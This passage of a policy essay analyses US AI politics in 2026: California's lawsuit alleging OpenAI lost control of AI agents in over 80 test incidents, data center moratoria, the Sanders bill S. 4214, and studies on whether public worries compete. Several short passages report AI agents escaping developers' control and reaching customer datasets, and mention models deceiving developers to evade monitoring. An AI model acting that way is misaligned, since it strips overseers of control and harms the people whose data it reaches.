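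State officials went furthest. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI on November 16. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about harm to a whole community. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed 27. Bonta wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up related profits, and penalize each defendant $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

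News accounts of the suit do not mention SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk. A violation of SB 53 could still be part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices generally. But SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident mainly when it injures or kills someone, and it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring only in some circumstances. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, which said the agents had reached five customer datasets. Part of a dispute about whether people can control AI therefore went to court as a dispute about whether a company had misled the public, though the nuisance claim addresses the danger more directly.

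The White House had responded similarly to an earlier alarm. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software flaws on its own. According to CSIS, by June the administration had set up a voluntary system for testing models before release and used export controls to keep foreigners from using Mythos. It needed no new statute because officials already had power over exports. In both cases the event mattered most to an office that could act at once, such as an attorney general's or an export regulator's.

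It is too early to say that the break-in failed to change the law. Most state legislatures had finished for the year before OpenAI disclosed it, and Congress was about to leave for the midterms. By late October only California, New York and Illinois had frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and all three predated the break-in. The 2027 sessions will provide better evidence. If many states pass laws on AI agents without a large membership group pressing for them, the organization test will look weaker.

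### The six risks compared

| Risk | Main groups | Legal tools | Laws, by tracker or count | Other reasons for a low number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children and chatbots | Child-safety groups and bereaved parents | Chatbot laws, consumer protection suits | 14 state laws in 2026 by July 1 (Brennen) | The number is high |
| Sexual deepfakes | Campaigners against image abuse | Criminal law, removal duties | One federal law; 47 states with some deepfake law by mid-2025 (Ballotpedia) | The number is high |
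| Job loss | Unions | Contracts, layoff reports | None under employment in Steptoe's opening list, August 3, 2026 | Evidence of job losses was mixed |
| Privacy | Small specialist groups and one wealthy sponsor | General data laws | 19 states after California, May 2026 (Loeb & Loeb) | Few laws are specific to AI because general ones cover part of the problem |
| Copyright | Authors, publishers and record companies | Lawsuits under existing law | No federal law on AI training | Federal law limits the states, and the courts are deciding |
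| Catastrophic risk | Small AI safety groups, with some union support | Disclosure, incident reports, audits in Illinois | Three states, October 22, 2026 (AEI) | Few companies to cover, federal action through export controls, and doubt about the size of the risk |

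## Does the data center fight help or hinder other rules on AI?

In March 2026, about 200 people in San Francisco protested the race to build more powerful AI. It was the largest AI safety protest in American history, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Six months earlier, hundreds of people had come to a planning meeting about a data center in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents. More than 100 spoke against the project. People who want rules on AI itself disagree about whether crowds like Howell's can help them. Some think the crowds could bring them bargaining power and recruits. Others expect politicians to block a few data centers, take the credit and leave AI models unregulated.

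### Leverage and recruits

AI companies need new data centers but can manage without new laws on their models, so congressional inaction often suits them. If construction were halted, inaction would hurt them too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, describes a national halt as a way to slow AI and "give democracy a chance to catch up." Understanding AI adds that a halt could serve groups with little else in common, giving neighbors a reprieve and advocates of AI safety, child welfare and labor rights leverage for the laws they want.

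Halting data center construction can help win rules on AI only if the people who control the halt would trade it for those rules. A county board can't write such rules, and many residents would settle for less. A national halt is different because Congress can legislate on both data centers and AI models.

The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues for a national halt for a more practical reason. It calls local opposition a collective action problem, because a developer that meets resistance in one district can move to the next. It cites a project that moved from Memphis across the state line to Mississippi, where it affected people who breathe the same air. The institute wants a pause to give local governments, states and utility commissions time to write rules. It praises the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, but the rules it wants are mostly about data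 centers.

The other hope is that people who come to a hearing about their electric bills will stay to argue about AI. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders call opposition to data centers "just a starting point". They want the movement to go on to state regulation of AI, taxes on computing, and AI systems under public control.

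They also share some of the other side's doubts. They suspect that AI companies would rather argue about how fast they build than about how schools, hospitals and law firms use their products. They think that opponents mostly defeat speculative projects that might never have opened. After officials in Saline Township, Michigan, a town of 3,000, rejected a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle, the developers sued and forced a settlement that let them build.

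There is some evidence that the data center fight is drawing people into support for other rules on AI. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) introduces a "Limits to AI Act" from CASSE, a group that campaigns against endless economic growth. The article discusses the risk of human extinction alongside energy, water and noise, which few environmental groups had done. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, responded to the midterms by calling for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities.

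But people who move from the data center fight to wider AI causes would find that those causes conflict. Schneier and Sanders treat talk of superintelligence as marketing that serves the companies. The labor journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Senator Sanders's remarks on existential risk were "alienating" to some on the labor left. A programmer who feared human extinction attended a February protest in Britain organized by an AI safety group and a left-leaning group, and complained that it felt like a generic event against big technology companies. In a North Carolina congressional primary, Senator Sanders and a committee led by an AI safety advocate backed opposing candidates.

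Recruits also have to learn what there is to regulate. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* suggests asking a friendly county commissioner to add a clause to a data center ban that would keep AI companies from releasing untested models in the county. The writer doesn't expect the clause to survive and mainly wants people to think about what an "untested model" is. Trying this would take little effort, but a company could get the clause struck down without challenging the rest of the ban.

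### What S. 4214 asks for

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposal is the most serious attempt to combine limits on data centers with other rules on AI in one law. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 4214, on March 25, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with ten findings, most of which quote technology executives. Six contain predictions that AI or robots will take over a large share of human work. Another quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. Only the tenth is about a specific data center, Meta's planned site in Louisiana, which will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. Six further findings cite calls to regulate or pause AI. None of the sixteen findings mentions water, noise or household bills.

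The bill would halt work on any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover any site above 20 MW that can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or that cools its components with liquid. An inspector could check those features without knowing what the computers do. Construction could not "commence or proceed", so half-finished sites would stop too, until Congress had passed laws ensuring that:

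- federal officials review and approve AI products before release, so that they are safe and do not threaten privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses;
- new data centers do not raise utility bills or harm the environment, and they have community approval, union jobs and no subsidies.

Even if Congress passed everything on the list, the halt on construction would continue unless one of those laws expressly ended it.

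The reporting duties differ sharply from the findings. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports with 11 kinds of information about each data center, including its energy and water use, emissions, cooling chemicals, noise, wages and subsidies. The secretary could issue subpoenas and inspect sites. None of the 11 items covers which models a site trains, how much computing they take or whether they are dangerous.

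The bill assigns each job that the government could start at once to a named official. The Energy Secretary would report on data centers, and the Commerce Secretary would block exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The bill's instructions about data centers are detailed, but because no existing agency licenses AI models, it specifies only that "the Federal Government" will approve AI products and leaves the rest to a later law.

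The lack of an agency doesn't explain everything. The Energy Department doesn't normally police noise or wages, but the bill gives it those subjects anyway. The bill doesn't ask the department to report on how much computing a company uses or whether a model helps with weapons design, though the department has people who could. It runs some of the world's largest supercomputers and the laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

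The bill's public descriptions also vary in how much they say about AI. The Senate release says the safeguards would protect "the future of humanity", while the release for the June House version, from the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, says they would protect "long-term economic and social stability". Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* observed that Sanders did not lead with existential risk. When a reader objected in the comments that the bill's findings do, the writer replied that citing Sanders's public statement was deliberate.

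Sanders later wrote a separate bill about AI itself. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) describes an August letter that asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to keep their promises to stop if their systems became too risky. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. The announcement from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, doesn't mention data centers. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would need the agency's approval before releasing an advanced system. The September bill would therefore create a regulator, which S. 4214 did not.

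Sanders was already worried about AI in March, when the findings of S. 4214 quoted Hinton, so this does not prove that a fight about buildings leads to rules on AI. The August letter cited AI systems that had escaped their developers' control and researchers who had used AI to make new viruses. Those events would probably have moved Sanders without any data center campaign. The AI safety movement also did not unite behind the September bill. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), while the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

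### The case that it distracts

Andy Masley, who writes about AI's environmental effects, has spent a year and a half correcting claims about data centers. Masley thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic, and considers the backlash against data centers neutral to somewhat harmful for AI safety, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

Masley's main worry is that voters would see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on the AI industry than one who wants strict regulation of AI models. A politician who has backed a moratorium would then seem to have acted on AI already, and a law on frontier models may seem like an unnecessary second bill. Like Hilgartner and Bosk, Masley treats public attention as scarce.

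The backlash may also mislead people about AI. Someone who believes that a chatbot wastes enormous amounts of water to produce rubbish has little reason to fear that AI will become powerful. Masley adds that a shortage of computing power would mostly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users, while companies kept training stronger models. People would then have less experience of what AI can do just as it became more capable.

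Others object to the national halt. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that an American halt would not slow China, and that a failed one could set back the movement for a treaty against superintelligence. Asterisk argues that a halt would push data centers to places with weaker rules, and the United States would lose the leverage of having them on its own territory. It also objects that the export ban depends on American priorities unrelated to AI safety. Read literally, the ban could cut off a country that approves every AI model before release but has no rule on union jobs. From the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers a tempting shortcut that does not give the public control over how AI develops.

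One good reply to Masley comes from Masley's own argument. Masley thinks the backlash is mostly about data centers and hardly about AI, and polls broadly support this view. If so, a moratorium should do little to satisfy the demand for AI rules, because most opponents weren't asking for them. If many opponents do see a moratorium as action on AI, then some of them already care about AI and could be recruited to support other rules. The worry that a moratorium will be counted as action on AI applies most to politicians and journalists, who may treat both subjects as "AI" even when voters don't.

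Masley also says he would be badly wrong if the backlash led to a national moratorium with strict export controls. The Sanders bill, S. 4214, proposes exactly that, so his objections apply much more to state and county bans than to the bill. But the bill has very little chance of passing soon, and the backlash has so far produced only state and local bans.

David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a nonprofit to warn the public about AI, says in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026) that voters want a pause on AI development itself. The votes on data centers can't show that, though Krueger also cites polls that ask about a pause directly. Krueger agrees that stopping new data centers isn't enough and proposes that factories stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models. That would answer Masley's complaint about users paying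 for a slowdown that misses the training runs, but it requires governments to control chip production, which counties can't do.

### Five to ten hours

Masley cites an estimate by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban on new data centers in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that developers would not build the blocked data centers elsewhere. Masley does not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct roughly.

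A year has 8,760 hours, so a delay of 5 to 10 hours is about 0.06% to 0.11% of a year's progress. One way to get a number that small is to multiply the hours in a year by three fractions:

delay = 8,760 × *S* × *C* × *R*

- *S* is the state's share of the new computing capacity that AI companies would have gained that year.
- *C* is the share of AI progress that depends on new capacity, as opposed to better methods or data.
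- *R* is the share of the blocked capacity that would have gone to research and training, as opposed to serving customers.

If *S* is 1%, *C* is 50% and *R* is 15%, the delay is 6.6 hours. These values are illustrative guesses, and Narayanan may have used other values or a different method. If *S* and *C* stay the same, any *R* between about 11% and 23% gives a delay of 5 to 10 hours.

| Case | Delay |
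| --- | --- |
| One state with 1% of new capacity, nothing rebuilt elsewhere | 7 hours |
| The same, but developers rebuild four-fifths of it elsewhere | 1 hour |
| One state with 15% of new capacity | 4 days |
| States with 41% of new capacity | 11 days |
| The same states, if all the blocked capacity was for research | 75 days |

The 41% is an estimate of the share of planned capacity in states that back a pause, cited in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026). The table probably overstates the delay, because it assumes that all those states act at once and that AI companies have no new capacity coming online abroad.

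*R* is the hardest value to estimate because it depends on how companies divide scarce computing between training and customers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calculates that the leading developers could keep increasing the computing they use for training fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if their total capacity grew more slowly, by giving training a larger share. Customers would then absorb the shortage, and a one-year ban might cause no delay at first. MacCarthy and Klaus instead expect scarce capacity to make training so expensive that companies would concentrate on running existing models, which bring in the revenue, and this would lengthen the delay. While the companies are racing each other, they seem more likely to protect training, though nervous investors could change that.

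The formula also treats every data center alike. Masley says that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, so a ban that stopped one of them would matter far more than that campus's share of capacity suggests. A ban on permits mostly affects buildings that would have opened a year or more later. Epoch AI expects shortages to make it harder to run the experiments that lead to better methods, so *C* would rise as shortages got worse.

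Under most of these assumptions, a single state's ban does very little to slow AI, and even 75 days would not give Congress time to write a law. This weakens the bargaining argument less than it might seem to, because a company that lacks the capacity to serve its customers loses money whether or not its research slows. Any leverage opponents have over AI companies probably comes from that lost revenue.

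### Do worries compete?

Researchers have tested parts of the distraction argument, though not on data centers. In the closest study on AI, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms, such as bias, or described its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which had worried them more than catastrophe to begin with.

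This finding is mildly encouraging for people who want to bring AI into the data center fight, because it suggests that talk of extinction will not make residents stop worrying about their water supply. But Masley has the opposite concern, that attention to local harms will distract people from distant ones. The study also tested only brief exposure to headlines, which is very different from a two-year campaign, and it measured people's worries, not their votes or how legislators used their time.

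A broader idea is that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear pushes out an old one. The psychologist Elke Weber popularized the phrase in work on climate change. The pandemic was a chance to test the idea. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that Covid had reduced their concern about the climate. Matthew Sisco, Weber and others later used surveys and social media posts to study worry and attention separately. They found that attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid rose, but worry about climate change did not fall.

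That distinction fits the AI debate well. Residents who fight a data center can probably stay worried about AI and jobs, but reporters and legislative committees have limited time. The pandemic took up far more attention than data centers do, so the effect on AI rules would presumably be smaller.

The experiments that best support Masley's view are about remedies. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) asked people whether they supported a carbon tax. Some also heard about a much gentler policy, which would enroll households in a green energy plan unless they opted out. Across six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, hearing about the gentler policy reduced support for the tax, even though people could favor both. The researchers suggest that the green plan gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. The effect disappeared when they told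 participants how little the plan would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

A data center moratorium could weaken support for rules on AI models in the same way, but only among people who see it as a remedy for the same problem. Someone who wants a pause to protect a well has no reason to think that it deals with chatbots or rogue agents. A moratorium is also blunt and costly, unlike a painless change to an electricity plan, so it may give less false hope. For people who do see it as action on AI, the experiments suggest that explaining how little a state ban slows AI could help prevent this effect.

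### New York and Texas

If restrictions on data centers satisfied the demand for AI rules, states that restricted them should pass fewer other AI laws. Only New York and Texas had imposed statewide pauses, according to Interconnected's *Fear of AI bubble could pop the bubble*, and both already had other AI laws. New York has the RAISE Act, and Texas passed a general AI law in 2025 that, among other things, bans systems designed to encourage self-harm. In December 2025, Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* listed both among the states whose AI rules the coming executive order would put at risk. California and Illinois have laws on catastrophic risk but no statewide pause on data centers.

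Nothing in this record suggests that the two kinds of law exclude each other, but it can't show whether one helps or hinders the other. New York and Texas passed those AI laws before they paused data centers, so the pauses could not have caused or prevented them. The Texas legislature holds its regular sessions in odd-numbered years, so it had none in 2026 in which a pause could have displaced an AI bill. New York's legislature did spend time on data centers in 2026, passing its own moratorium bill weeks before the governor's order, but a count of laws can't show whether that displaced an AI bill. Large states also tend to pass more laws on most subjects, and a state where people distrust technology companies may restrict both their buildings and their products. A count would then show the two kinds of law rising together even if each pause had reduced support for an AI bill.

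Researchers could check whether legislators whose districts receive a data center proposal later sponsor more or fewer AI bills than similar colleagues. They could also repeat the carbon tax experiment with AI, telling half of a sample that their state has just paused data centers and then asking everyone about safety rules for AI models. The first real test of the pauses will come in 2027, when legislators in both states can vote on AI bills again.
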